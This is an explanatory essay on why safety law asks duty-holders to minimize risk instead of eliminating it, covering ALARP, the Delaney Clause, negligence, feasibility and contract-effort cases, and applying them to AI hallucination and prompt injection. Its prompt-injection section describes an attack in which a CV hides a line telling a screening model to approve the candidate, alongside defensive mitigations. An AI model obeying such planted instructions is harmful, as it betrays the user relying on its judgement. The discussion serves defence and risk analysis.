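# Why safety standards say minimize instead of eliminate, and how to judge whether an AI developer has done it

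## Why safety duties ask for less risk and not for none

A safety duty is an obligation that the law or an organisation's own rules place on whoever creates a risk to other people. Most are minimize-type duties, which require the person responsible to reduce a risk to some limit of effort, cost or feasibility, but not to zero. For example, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires British employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Factories and railways used such wording for decades before it reached the companies that build artificial intelligence, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

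A *hazard* is something that can cause harm. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of water on a staircase, which somebody could slip on. A *risk* is the likelihood that a hazard will cause harm, combined with how bad the harm would be. A puddle on station stairs at rush hour is a greater risk than one on cellar steps that nobody uses, although the hazard is the same.

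The *duty-holder* is the person or company that must reduce the risk, here the station's operator. A *safeguard* is any measure that makes failures less frequent or less harmful, such as a mop or a handrail. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. For example, passengers still sometimes fall on a dry staircase with a good handrail.

A *failure mode* is a specific way a system can go wrong. A kettle may fail to switch off when the water boils, or it may leak at the base, and these faults have different causes and repairs. A language model, a program that produces text by predicting the next word, has failure modes such as inventing a source and helping with a forbidden request.

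Lawmakers seldom require zero risk because most risks can be eliminated only by stopping the activity. The station could prevent all falls on its stairs by closing them. British law expects a duty-holder to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and HSE's guide lists as a fallacy the belief that there will be no accidents after that. HSE tells its staff to expect harm sometimes even then, which it calls "an uncomfortable thought for many people" but an inescapable one, because nobody can entirely remove the risk of an activity without stopping it. This is partly why, in HSE's account, risk assessments also feed into plans for what to do when something goes wrong.

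Safeguards bring risks of their own. Airbags save adults in crashes, but early designs inflated with enough force to kill small children in the front seat. A rule that allowed no deaths from airbags would have required removing them, and the people they save would have died. Similarly, a language model that refuses every question about medicines never gives a wrong dose, but it can't help a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets.

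### The Delaney Clause

In 1958, the U.S. Congress added a zero-risk standard for cancer, the Delaney Clause, to the food statutes. It barred any food additive that induces cancer in people or animals, regardless of dose or benefit.

*Legislative History of the Pesticide Residues Amendment of 1954* sets out how unevenly the ban applied to pesticides. On raw crops, regulators weighed the consumer's health against the need for an adequate food supply. Processed food came under the Delaney Clause, except that a residue approved on the raw crop needed no further approval if processing did not raise its concentration above the raw-crop limit. A carcinogenic residue could therefore be lawful on a fresh tomato but unlawful in tomato paste, which has lost most of its water. According to the National Academies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then also refused to approve such a residue on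 a raw crop if any part of that crop went into a product in which residues concentrated.

The clause also became stricter without any change in its text. It set no threshold, so a more sensitive instrument could bring an unchanged food under the ban by detecting traces of a carcinogen that earlier instruments had missed. New animal tests could have the same effect by showing that an approved substance was a carcinogen.

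In 1988 the EPA tried to avoid the absolute rule by interpreting it to allow an exception for negligible risk. According to the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, the EPA generally took this to mean an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or less, calculated using cautious assumptions. The Los Angeles Times' *Opening the Door for Carcinogens* objected that the policy gave a "highly politicized" agency broad discretion over how much contamination to allow. This objection is the best argument for an absolute rule, which leaves officials and companies nothing to bargain over.

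The exception lasted until July 1992, when a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA had violated the clause by keeping its approval of four pesticides. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the EPA had approved benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin as food additives when no evidence linked them to cancer. It found in 1988 that they were carcinogens, but declined to withdraw approval because the risk was negligible. After the ruling, the EPA proposed to revoke the approvals for processed food, but the GAO found in 1994 that it still had not revoked the matching approvals for raw crops.

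Full enforcement would not have eliminated the risk either. According to FoodReview, strict application of the clause would have removed only about 55 percent of the estimated dietary cancer risk from pesticides. The other 45 percent came from foods with no processed form, which the clause did not cover.

In August 1996, Congress dropped the zero-risk standard for pesticides. The Food Quality Protection Act removed pesticide residues from the Delaney clause and put them under a new standard, a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. Frank Cross's *The Consequences of Consensus* recounts the Act's history. The clause stayed in force for other additives. Meadows (1996) admired its "clear, brave language" but did not much mourn it, because she thought that industry had defeated zero tolerance long before and that the wording had given the public false comfort. For forty years, officials had often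 used their judgement about which small risks to allow despite the absolute wording, and much of that judgement had no basis in the statute.

### Eliminate first, then reduce

Many safety rules still require a duty-holder to try to eliminate risk first. Under Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2011, a duty-holder must eliminate risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and may minimize them instead only where elimination is not reasonably practicable. European machinery law follows a similar sequence. The designer removes hazards through the design itself where possible, puts guards around what is left, and warns users about the residual risk.

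Cleaning a building's windows from the pavement with a long pole eliminates the risk of falling off the building, while working at height in a harness only makes a fatal fall much less likely. Under an eliminate-first rule, an employer needs a reason why the pole would not work before choosing the harness, however good the harness is.

The order matters because an AI developer has to explain why it could not rule out a failure before it can take credit for making that failure rare.

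### Invented answers

Researchers have argued about this most over hallucinations, which are fluent, confident answers that are false. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) offers a proof that no developer can eliminate them. The proof treats a model as a computable function, a procedure that takes any string of text and returns another after finitely many steps. It treats the truth as a function *f* that assigns exactly one correct answer to every question. A model counts as hallucinating if, however much training it has had, its output still differs from *f* on some question.

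The proof is a diagonal argument. If a program can list a family of models one after another, as it can with today's language models, we can number the models, counting each stage of a model's training separately. We can also number all possible questions. We then define the correct answers so that the answer to question 0 differs from model 0's output, the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's output, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. If the correct answer to question *i* must differ from the outputs of all the models from 0 to *i*, every model is wrong infinitely often.

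The proof is valid, but it shows less than the paper's title suggests. It constructs *f* to defeat the models, and doesn't show that the questions people really ask behave like that. Because each question has only one correct answer, a model that outputs "I don't know" also counts as hallucinating unless *f* gives those exact words.

Infinitely many questions can still be very rare in practice. For example, there are infinitely many possible prompts longer than a billion characters, but nobody types them. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the negative theorem and strengthen it slightly. But they also prove that the *probability* of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes, given enough good training data, a suitable training method and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be.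 They conclude that when a working product invents answers at a noticeable rate, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the theory of computation.

For many facts, though, enough data do not exist. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, worked out what follows for a base model, one that has been through only the first stage of training, in which it learns to imitate a huge body of text. They use the model as a judge. It assigns a probability to every plausible statement, so one can count a statement as valid if that probability is above a threshold and as an error if it is below. They prove that the share of errors in what the model writes is at least

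2 × (its error rate as a judge) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of plausible false ones) − δ,

where δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. For birthdays the middle term is tiny, because 364 dates are wrong for every one that is right, and the first stage of training pushes δ towards zero. No pattern connects a person's name to a date, so the model judges unfamiliar birthdays badly and must write them badly too. In a simplified setting, if 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training data appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

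A finished product can escape this bound because its δ need not be small. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that uses a fixed database of answers and a calculator, outputs "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, OpenAI writes that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

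A system that abstains to avoid errors gives fewer answers, and in some domains this loss is mathematically unavoidable. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers systems that may answer yes, no or "abstain". If a program answered yes to every statement that a sufficiently rich theory of arithmetic can prove, and no to every statement the theory can refute, its yes-answers would mark out a computable boundary between the two groups. Logicians have long known that no such boundary exists, so a program that never errs must abstain on some questions that have a settled answer. This limit does not apply in simpler domains, such as arithmetic with addition only, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often a real model errs.

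*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how reducing wrong answers can also reduce right ones. Four leading models of late 2025 were each given 4,326 short factual questions. In one condition, each model simply answered. In the other, it produced two independent answers and abstained if they disagreed. The reported scores imply that wrong answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from about 28 percent of questions to about 9 percent, while right answers fell from 71 to 61 percent. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, wrong answers fell from about 30 to 20 percent and right ones from 37 to 34. This check was deliberately crude, and better ones exist, but all four models lost some correct answers along with the wrong ones.

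A developer could eliminate invented answers today by shipping something close to the database and calculator, but few people would want it. Calling hallucination unavoidable is therefore too strong. A developer can more defensibly claim that reducing errors further would lose correct answers worth more than avoiding those errors, and an outsider can check that tradeoff.

### Hidden instructions

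Prompt injection is a harder case, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why this is hard to fix in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. In one example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve the application. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, and engineers removed its cause by making the database treat whatever a user types as data and never as a command. A language model has no such division, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts the next piece from all of it. David C concluded that developers may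 never fully fix the problem, that it will remain a residual risk, and that buyers should beware of products that claim to "stop" it.

Two weeks later OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about its web browser with a built-in AI agent. The company called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025) and likened it to scams and social engineering. It also expected to keep reducing the real-world risk through rapid response (quoted in TechRadar, *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*). The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objected that the comparison moves responsibility towards the user, because people can learn to spot a scam but only OpenAI can repair its model. The objection is fair, but it concerns who must act and does not show that a complete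 repair exists.

Statements from 2026 are no more hopeful. In June, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues software weaknesses, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". In October, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Sol was 99.99 percent robust against direct attacks and 97.13 percent robust against indirect ones, where the instruction sits in outside content (Riley Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the second figure is the share of attacks that failed, and if attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 24 tries. On 2 December, Mick McNeil, chief executive of the vendor Deliverance AI, said that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says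 banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*). A vendor has an interest in keeping expectations modest, but the British agency has no product to sell and takes the same view.

None of this is a proof. David C's argument is about current language models, and a design that kept instructions and data separate would change the conclusion.

Developers can eliminate some of the consequences of prompt injection even though they cannot eliminate the attack. David C recommends using ordinary code, outside the model, to limit what the system can do, and passes on a rule from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's material. Under this rule, a model that reads strangers' email has no access to the bank account, so a hidden sentence cannot make it send money, though it may still distort the model's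 summary of the email. Where even that is intolerable, David C advises that the task may not suit a language model at all, which applies HSE's point about stopping the activity to one use of the software.

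## First step: read what the wording demands

Minimize-type duties come in many wordings, such as "reasonable care", "to the extent feasible" and "as far as possible". They look interchangeable, but a safeguard that is compulsory under one may be optional under another. Four questions bring out the differences:

1. Does cost count? Some duties let the duty-holder weigh the price of a safeguard against the harm it prevents. Others consider only whether anyone can do it.
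2. Whose resources set the limit? A struggling firm may be unable to pay for a safeguard that most of its industry could easily afford.
3. Who must prove that enough was done? When the evidence is thin, the side with the burden of proof usually loses.
4. Is there a level of risk that no cost excuses? Without one, a duty-holder that has taken every affordable precaution may carry on, however dangerous the activity remains.

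A dictionary rarely answers these questions. The answers come from court rulings, statutory definitions and regulators' guidance.

### Reasonable care

The law of negligence requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand expressed this duty as a formula. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for his absence. Hand reasoned that an owner owes a precaution when

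B < P × L,

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause.

Suppose a moored barge has a 5 percent chance of breaking loose over a winter, which would cause $500,000 of damage. A night watchman would cost $20,000 and cut the chance to 2 percent. He would prevent 3 percent of $500,000, or $15,000, in expected damage. This is less than his wages, so the owner need not hire him. If a breakaway would cause $1 million of damage instead, the watchman would prevent $30,000 in expected damage, and an owner who didn't hire him would be negligent.

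In the example, P is the reduction in probability due to the watchman. Multiplying the full 5 percent by $500,000 gives $25,000, which would lead to the wrong conclusion that the owner had a duty to provide the watchman even in the first case.

The formula gives a dollar spent on precautions the same weight as a dollar of harm. The owner's wealth does not affect the answer, because courts consider what a reasonable owner would have done. The injured party has to prove negligence. No risk is too high in principle if precautions cost enough. But for some activities, such as blasting, American courts make the people who carry them out pay for the harm, however careful they were.

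Judges seldom have figures like these, as Hand later admitted, so they often look at what others in the trade do. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had had working radios to receive the forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand held the owners liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

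### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

Under British workplace law, an employer may decline a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This test goes back to the coal-mining case *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). It would probably require the owner in the first example to hire the watchman, because $20,000 is not grossly more than $15,000.

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) distinguishes this test from two stricter ones in British statutes. An absolute duty must be met whatever the cost. A duty to do what is "practicable", without the word "reasonably", requires whatever current knowledge makes possible, and expense alone is a weak reason for not doing it. Even under the mildest wording, HSE does not normally accept less protection than current good practice would give, and it treats some risks as intolerable however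 much it would cost to reduce them.

The European Commission thought this wording was still too lenient. The European Union's Framework Directive of 1989 requires employers to keep workers safe and healthy "in every aspect related to the work", and does not mention practicability. It lets member states relieve employers of responsibility only for unforeseeable circumstances beyond the employers' control, or for exceptional events whose consequences they could not have avoided even with all due care. Britain, then a member, kept the wording of its 1974 Act. The Commission complained in 1997 and sued in 2005.

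The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (Case C-127/05, 2007) sets out both sides. The Commission relied partly on the directive's history. Some earlier directives included "reasonably practicable", later ones dropped it, and the negotiators refused a British and Irish request to add it to this one. The Commission also cited the preamble's statement that workers' safety "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations". British employers could escape responsibility by showing that a safeguard would have cost far too much, a much wider excuse than an unforeseeable event.

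Britain replied that the directive did not guarantee a workplace without risk. It described its own test as a narrow defence to a criminal charge. The employer had to prove the gross disproportion, and the courts ignored the employer's financial position. Britain added that criminal penalties deter employers better than damages, because employers can insure against damages. It also cited its low accident rate. According to HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), Great Britain had 1.1 workplace deaths per 100,000 workers in 2003, against an average of 2.5 across the EU. HSE advised some care with such comparisons, and they cannot show that the wording of the law explains the lower rate.

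The Commission lost, largely because of how it had argued its case. It had conceded that employers need not provide a zero-risk workplace and might even find some risks too small to need any safeguard, but it insisted that the employer should remain responsible if an accident followed. The Court replied that this amounted to liability without fault, which nothing in the directive required. Britain and Ireland had asked for the phrase because their courts would read an absolute duty literally. The negotiators could have refused that request without wanting liability without fault, so their refusal did not prove that the directive required it.

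The Court then considered whether the British wording required too little of employers before an accident. It found that the Commission had not explained clearly enough what duty the directive imposed, apart from liability after an accident. The Commission had to prove the infringement and could not rely on presumptions, so the Court dismissed the case.

The Court never ruled that employers may weigh money against safety, although HSE treated the judgment as an endorsement of the British phrase in its announcement. Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, complained of the judgment's "more than usually Delphic obscurity". McDonald reported that the Court's adviser, Advocate General Mengozzi, also recommended dismissing the case but had reservations about the British defence. A better-prepared challenge might have succeeded.

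### "To the extent feasible"

Under American law on toxic substances at work, cost matters only in determining what an industry can afford. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 governs how strictly the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets the exposure limits that employers must obey. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), OSHA must choose the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible" that no employee suffers material impairment of health. Congress added the reference to feasibility after Senator Peter Dominick warned that the original text could shut down every business in the country.

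The Supreme Court first decided when this duty begins. OSHA had cut the limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. The agency relied on a general policy for carcinogens that required industry to prove that some level of exposure was safe. The Court struck down the new limit in 1980. ELR's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980), a summary of the ruling, describes the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million as "sketchy at best".

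The lead opinion in the benzene case found that Congress wanted to eliminate significant harm, not guarantee absolute safety. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that OSHA could not shift the burden of proof to industry. Three justices wrote that the agency had to show that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million more likely than not presented a significant risk. They wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol fumes significant. OSHA reissued its limit of 1 part per million in 1987, this time with estimates of the risk.

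A year after the benzene ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court decided what OSHA must do once it has found a significant risk. The case concerned cotton dust, which causes byssinosis, a lung disease of textile workers. The textile industry argued that OSHA had to compare the costs of its dust limit with the benefits. The Court disagreed, because it read the word "feasible" in the law to mean "capable of being done". In its view, Congress had already done the balancing by putting workers' health above everything except feasibility.

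Feasibility still depends partly on what the industry can afford. A limit is not feasible if it would threaten the industry's survival, but it can be feasible even if it closes some firms that have fallen behind the rest. A control that costs ten times as much as the harm it prevents can therefore be required in a prosperous industry. The work may continue even if a significant risk remains at the strictest feasible limit.

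The cotton dust ruling also changed how others read "feasible". The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) hears employers' challenges to OSHA's citations. OSHRC's *Sun Ship Inc* (1982) recounts that the commission had for several years required weighing "all relevant cost and benefit factors" to decide whether controls were economically feasible. It then notes that the Supreme Court had since interpreted "feasible" in the Act as ruling out that weighing.

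### "As far as possible"

European law on medical devices comes closest to leaving cost out. A 1993 directive required manufacturers to "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible". Most manufacturers showed compliance by following ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, but its 2007 edition described reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable. A post in the professional forum thread *14971 and afap* explains that "practicable" in that edition had a technical part and an economic part. A manufacturer could stop when a further safeguard would make the device economically unsound.

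The European Commission objected in 2010. Two years later the European standards body CEN published a European edition, *Medical devices* (2012), which kept the same requirements but added annexes listing seven differences from the directives. According to the annex on the 1993 directive, manufacturers had to reduce risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations". They also had to reduce negligible risks, and could not stop at a threshold they had chosen themselves or count information given to users as a reduction in risk.

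On this reading, it was unclear when a manufacturer had done enough, because someone can nearly always add another sensor or backup. Notified bodies, the organisations that check devices before sale in the EU, raised this objection together with industry associations. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014) warned that a strict interpretation might keep safe and affordable devices from patients. It also quoted the directive's preamble, under which "minimizing" and "reducing" risk were to be interpreted in the light of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection".

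The group proposed that manufacturers could stop once they met a recognised safety standard for that type of device. If there was no standard, they could rely on the state of the art, best medical practice and historical data. They could also stop when further measures did not improve safety. The Commission did not accept the paper, and several of its contributors worked for companies that would have had to pay for the extra safeguards. The passage from the preamble is still a strong argument, since it shows the directive's drafters expected cost to play some part.

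*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), which replaced the directive, added a limit to the duty to reduce risks. Manufacturers must now reduce them "as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". For example, a pump that delivers drugs into a vein may sound an alarm when the flow is blocked. A more sensitive alarm catches more blockages, but beyond some point it sounds so often that nurses switch it off. The manufacturer should stop before that point, because beyond it patients would be worse off.

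This definition does not mention price, so a manufacturer cannot reject a better alarm merely because it would reduce profits. It is less clear whether the manufacturer can reject a safeguard that would make the pump too expensive for hospitals to buy. It could argue that patients would then lose the pump's benefit, but the definition does not mention affordability either.

The regulation also limits the remaining risk, which must be acceptable when weighed against the benefit to the patient. A heart pump for people who would otherwise die may therefore be far more dangerous than a thermometer. The regulation also covers some products with no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses, which must present either no risk or no more than the maximum acceptable risk consistent with a high level of protection.

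Some conflict with ISO 14971 remains. StarFish Medical's *Medical Device Risk Management* quotes a note in the 2019 edition that lets a manufacturer's policy use either "as low as reasonably practicable" or the regulation's formula, so a manufacturer could follow the standard and still fall short of European law. According to BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended*, a December 2021 amendment left the technical content unchanged but specified that the manufacturer's criteria for acceptable risk must satisfy the regulation. Anyone who reads that a company follows ISO 14971 should therefore ask which approach its policy uses.

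### "Best available technology"

Pollution law often bases the duty on what equipment exists. Under the EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, a technique is "available" if an industry could use it under economically and technically viable conditions, considering the costs and advantages, even if it is not used in the country concerned. The "best" techniques are those that most effectively protect the environment as a whole.

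The EU identifies these techniques for whole sectors, and national authorities base each plant's permit on them. Financial difficulties don't exempt a plant, but its operator can ask for a looser limit if the plant's location or design would make the cost of compliance disproportionate to the environmental benefit. If even the best techniques would leave the local air or water below a legal quality standard, the authority must add conditions to the permit.

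The American version may leave a regulator free not to require the most protective option. Power stations' cooling-water intakes kill fish, so the Clean Water Act requires them to use the "best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact". The most protective option was closed-cycle cooling, which reuses the same water and can reduce the deaths by up to 98 percent. The EPA did not require it of existing plants, partly because it would have cost about $3.5 billion a year, nine times as much as the rules the agency chose.

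A federal appeals court ruled that the EPA could not compare costs with benefits in this way, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Entergy Corp. v. Riverkeeper* (2009). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that "minimize" is a matter of degree and does not always mean the greatest possible reduction. The Supreme Court had earlier read "feasible" in the cotton dust case as ruling out such a comparison, although neither standard mentions cost.

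### Promises to try

Contracts often contain promises to make an effort without guaranteeing the result. In *Rhodia v Huntsman* (2007), the English High Court held that a party that promises "reasonable endeavours" probably needs to take only one reasonable course of action, while "best endeavours" requires all the reasonable courses open to it. A party that promises best endeavours must do what a prudent and determined person would do if they wanted the result for themselves.

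A promise to use best endeavours can require a company to lose money. Blackpool Airport had promised to use its best endeavours to promote the services of the budget airline Jet2, but later refused to handle Jet2's flights outside normal opening hours because it was losing money on them. In 2012 the Court of Appeal ruled against the airport. However, English courts do not expect a company to ruin itself to keep such a promise.

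The label matters less in Delaware, whose law governs many large American mergers. The state's courts have been reluctant to adopt the ranking that merger lawyers tend to use, which puts "best efforts" above "reasonable best efforts", and both above "commercially reasonable efforts". In *Williams v. Energy Transfer* (2017), the Delaware Supreme Court read promises of "commercially reasonable efforts" and "reasonable best efforts" as each requiring all reasonable steps.

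More depends on the contract's definition, particularly whose conduct it uses as the standard. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court distinguished inward-facing clauses, which measure a company against its own usual practice, from outward-facing clauses, which measure it against similar companies in the industry. Inward-facing clauses normally favour the company that made the promise, because its usual practice may be undemanding. They become much stricter when that company leads its industry and has promised the effort it gives its most important products.

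In 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion and agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached certain regulatory and sales milestones. J&J promised to pursue the regulatory milestones with "commercially reasonable efforts", which the contract defined as J&J's usual practice for "priority medical device products" of similar potential. J&J could consider ten factors, including safety, competition and expected profit, but it could not consider the cost of the extra payments or act to avoid them.

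J&J paid none of the extra money. It had put Auris's main robot, iPlatform, into a head-to-head contest with a robot from its own programme, Verb, and then combined the two projects. The trial judge contrasted this with Velys, an orthopaedic robot and J&J's only comparable priority product, which had gone through nothing similar. She also found that J&J's leaders had approved the combination partly because its value improved when they considered the effect on the extra payments.

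On appeal, J&J argued that the ten factors preserved its business judgement, and that "a merger agreement is not a suicide pact". The Delaware Supreme Court replied that the factors let J&J choose between reasonable routes to the milestones but not abandon the milestones for other goals, because otherwise the word "priority" would have meant nothing. J&J also pointed out that it had spent more than $2 billion on the programme. The courts rejected this argument because much of the money had gone to Verb and other projects, and because the clause concerned how J&J used its resources to reach the milestones, not the size of its budget.

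J&J was not liable for every milestone it missed. After a patient died in a study of a device that another Auris robot needed, J&J tried to persuade the regulator that no further clinical trial was necessary. It failed and missed the deadline, but the trial judge found its efforts commercially reasonable because it had really tried to reach the milestone.

J&J also won part of its appeal. The contract tied each regulatory payment to a fast form of approval called 510(k), which is for devices that resemble one already on the market. The regulator then closed this route for iPlatform's first use. The trial judge treated a slower form of approval as equivalent, but the Supreme Court rejected this because the parties could have foreseen the change and written it into the contract. The ruling removed $300 million in damages from the trial court's award of just over $1 billion and left the rest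 in place. According to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Auris's former shareholders, the final judgment on 26 January 2026 was for about $811 million.

An outward-facing clause, which measures a company's efforts against those of similar companies, can be easier to satisfy. The drug company Cephalon promised the former owners of Ception Therapeutics that it would put as much effort into a drug as a company with similar resources and expertise would, but later abandoned it. Price (2025) reports in *Del. Justices Reject Investor Suit Over Dropped Drug Prospect* that the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a decision in Cephalon's favour. If an AI developer promises commercially reasonable efforts on safety without defining the phrase, it is unclear whether those efforts should be compared with the effort it puts into its own most important products or with what its competitors do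 about safety.

The table applies the four questions to each wording.

| Wording | Does cost count? | Whose resources set the limit? | Who must prove the case? | Is there a risk that no cost excuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care (U.S. negligence) | Yes, with the same weight as expected harm | A reasonable person's | The injured party | No |
| "So far as is reasonably practicable" (Britain) | Yes, but only a gross excess is an excuse | Courts ignore the employer's own finances | The employer | Yes, in HSE's policy |
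| "To the extent feasible" (U.S. toxic substances at work) | Only as a test of what is affordable | The industry's | OSHA | No |
| "As far as possible" (EU medical devices) | Not in the definition, which depends on benefit to patients | Nobody's | The manufacturer, before sale | Yes, any risk that is unacceptable given the benefit |
| "Best available techniques" (EU pollution) | Yes, mainly when the EU chooses the techniques | The sector's | The operator, if it wants a looser limit | Yes, where pollution would breach a legal quality standard |
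| "Best endeavours" (English contracts) | Yes, but the party may have to accept losses | The party's own, short of ruin | Whoever alleges the breach | No |
| "Commercially reasonable efforts" (Delaware contracts) | Yes, within the contract's definition | The party's own or similar companies', depending on the clause | Whoever alleges the breach | No |

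## The reasonably practicable test, step by step

British regulators have turned the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" into a procedure. A company places a risk in one of three bands, adopts good practice, lists the further safeguards it could add, compares their costs with their benefits, and checks how much the answer depends on uncertain figures. HSE's inspectors follow the same steps when they judge the company's work.

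### Edwards v National Coal Board

The case that defined "reasonably practicable" concerned a timberman, a mine worker who props up roofs and walls. He died when a hidden defect caused part of the wall of an underground road to fall. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a summary by the British legal advice organisation CASCAIDr, the Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The owner could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach had not been reasonably practicable.

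Lord Justice Asquith held in 1949 that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner was excused only if that sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

The Coal Board lost because it had never made the computation. Its officials had not considered whether to support this road, although more than half of the existing roads had artificial supports.

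Lawyers disagree about whether the disproportion must still be gross. SHP's *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, a trade magazine article, points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the 1974 Act that HSE enforces. In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), a case about a roof fall in a gypsum mine, Lord Reid wrote that an owner must take a practicable precaution unless that would be unreasonable in the whole circumstances. He warned judges not to reach that conclusion lightly when lives may be at stake, but did not use the word "gross" there. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), Lord Mance wrote that the criteria for reasonable practicability are largely those for the ordinary duty of care, which would bring the British test closer to Learned Hand's formula.

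HSE has kept the stricter reading. Australia's parliament wrote it into the Work Health and Safety Act 2011, under which duty-holders must consider whether the cost of a safeguard is "grossly disproportionate to the risk". The dispute matters most for safeguards that cost somewhat more than they are worth. A company in Britain that relies on the milder reading to decline such a safeguard may have to defend that reading in court.

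### Placing the risk in a band

HSE set out its three bands in 1992, in a document on nuclear power stations. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide for British pipeline operators, gives the limits as annual chances of death.

| Band | Workers | Public | What the duty-holder must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, or stop |
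| Tolerable if ALARP | Between the limits | Between the limits | Add every safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Keep to up-to-date good practice |

A 1 in 5,000 chance of dying each year is in the middle band for a worker but intolerable for someone living next door. Inspectors apply the limits to a hypothetical person at the greatest risk, because averaging the risk over a whole town would hide the danger to a family beside the factory fence.

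These limits can miss an accident that is unlikely to kill any particular person but would kill many people at once. HSE calls this *societal risk* and considers it separately. It regards an accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if it is estimated to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. UKOPA writes that for pipelines, societal risk usually matters more than the risk to any individual.

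### Good practice and further safeguards

*Good practice* means the controls that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law for a given kind of case. A duty-holder must use these controls, or others at least as effective, even if it estimates that the risk is low. HSE settles the great majority of cases at this step, without arithmetic. The unusually high standards of a few companies become good practice for everyone else only if HSE evaluates and adopts them.

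New technology may have no recognised good practice. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss *safety cases* for advanced AI, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In their view, one of the biggest difficulties is that AI developers lack the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. Where good practice is missing or incomplete, HSE expects duty-holders to follow whatever applies and then work from first principles.

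The duty-holder must next list what else it could do. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards and since withdrawn, reduces the task to two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" According to the guidance, the answer to the first question will rarely be "nothing", even if the company does not count shutting the plant as an option. *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis* (Rushton, 2006), an HSE inspector's talk to pipeline operators, gives the example of a tank of toxic liquid, which its owner could move, bury or protect where it stands.

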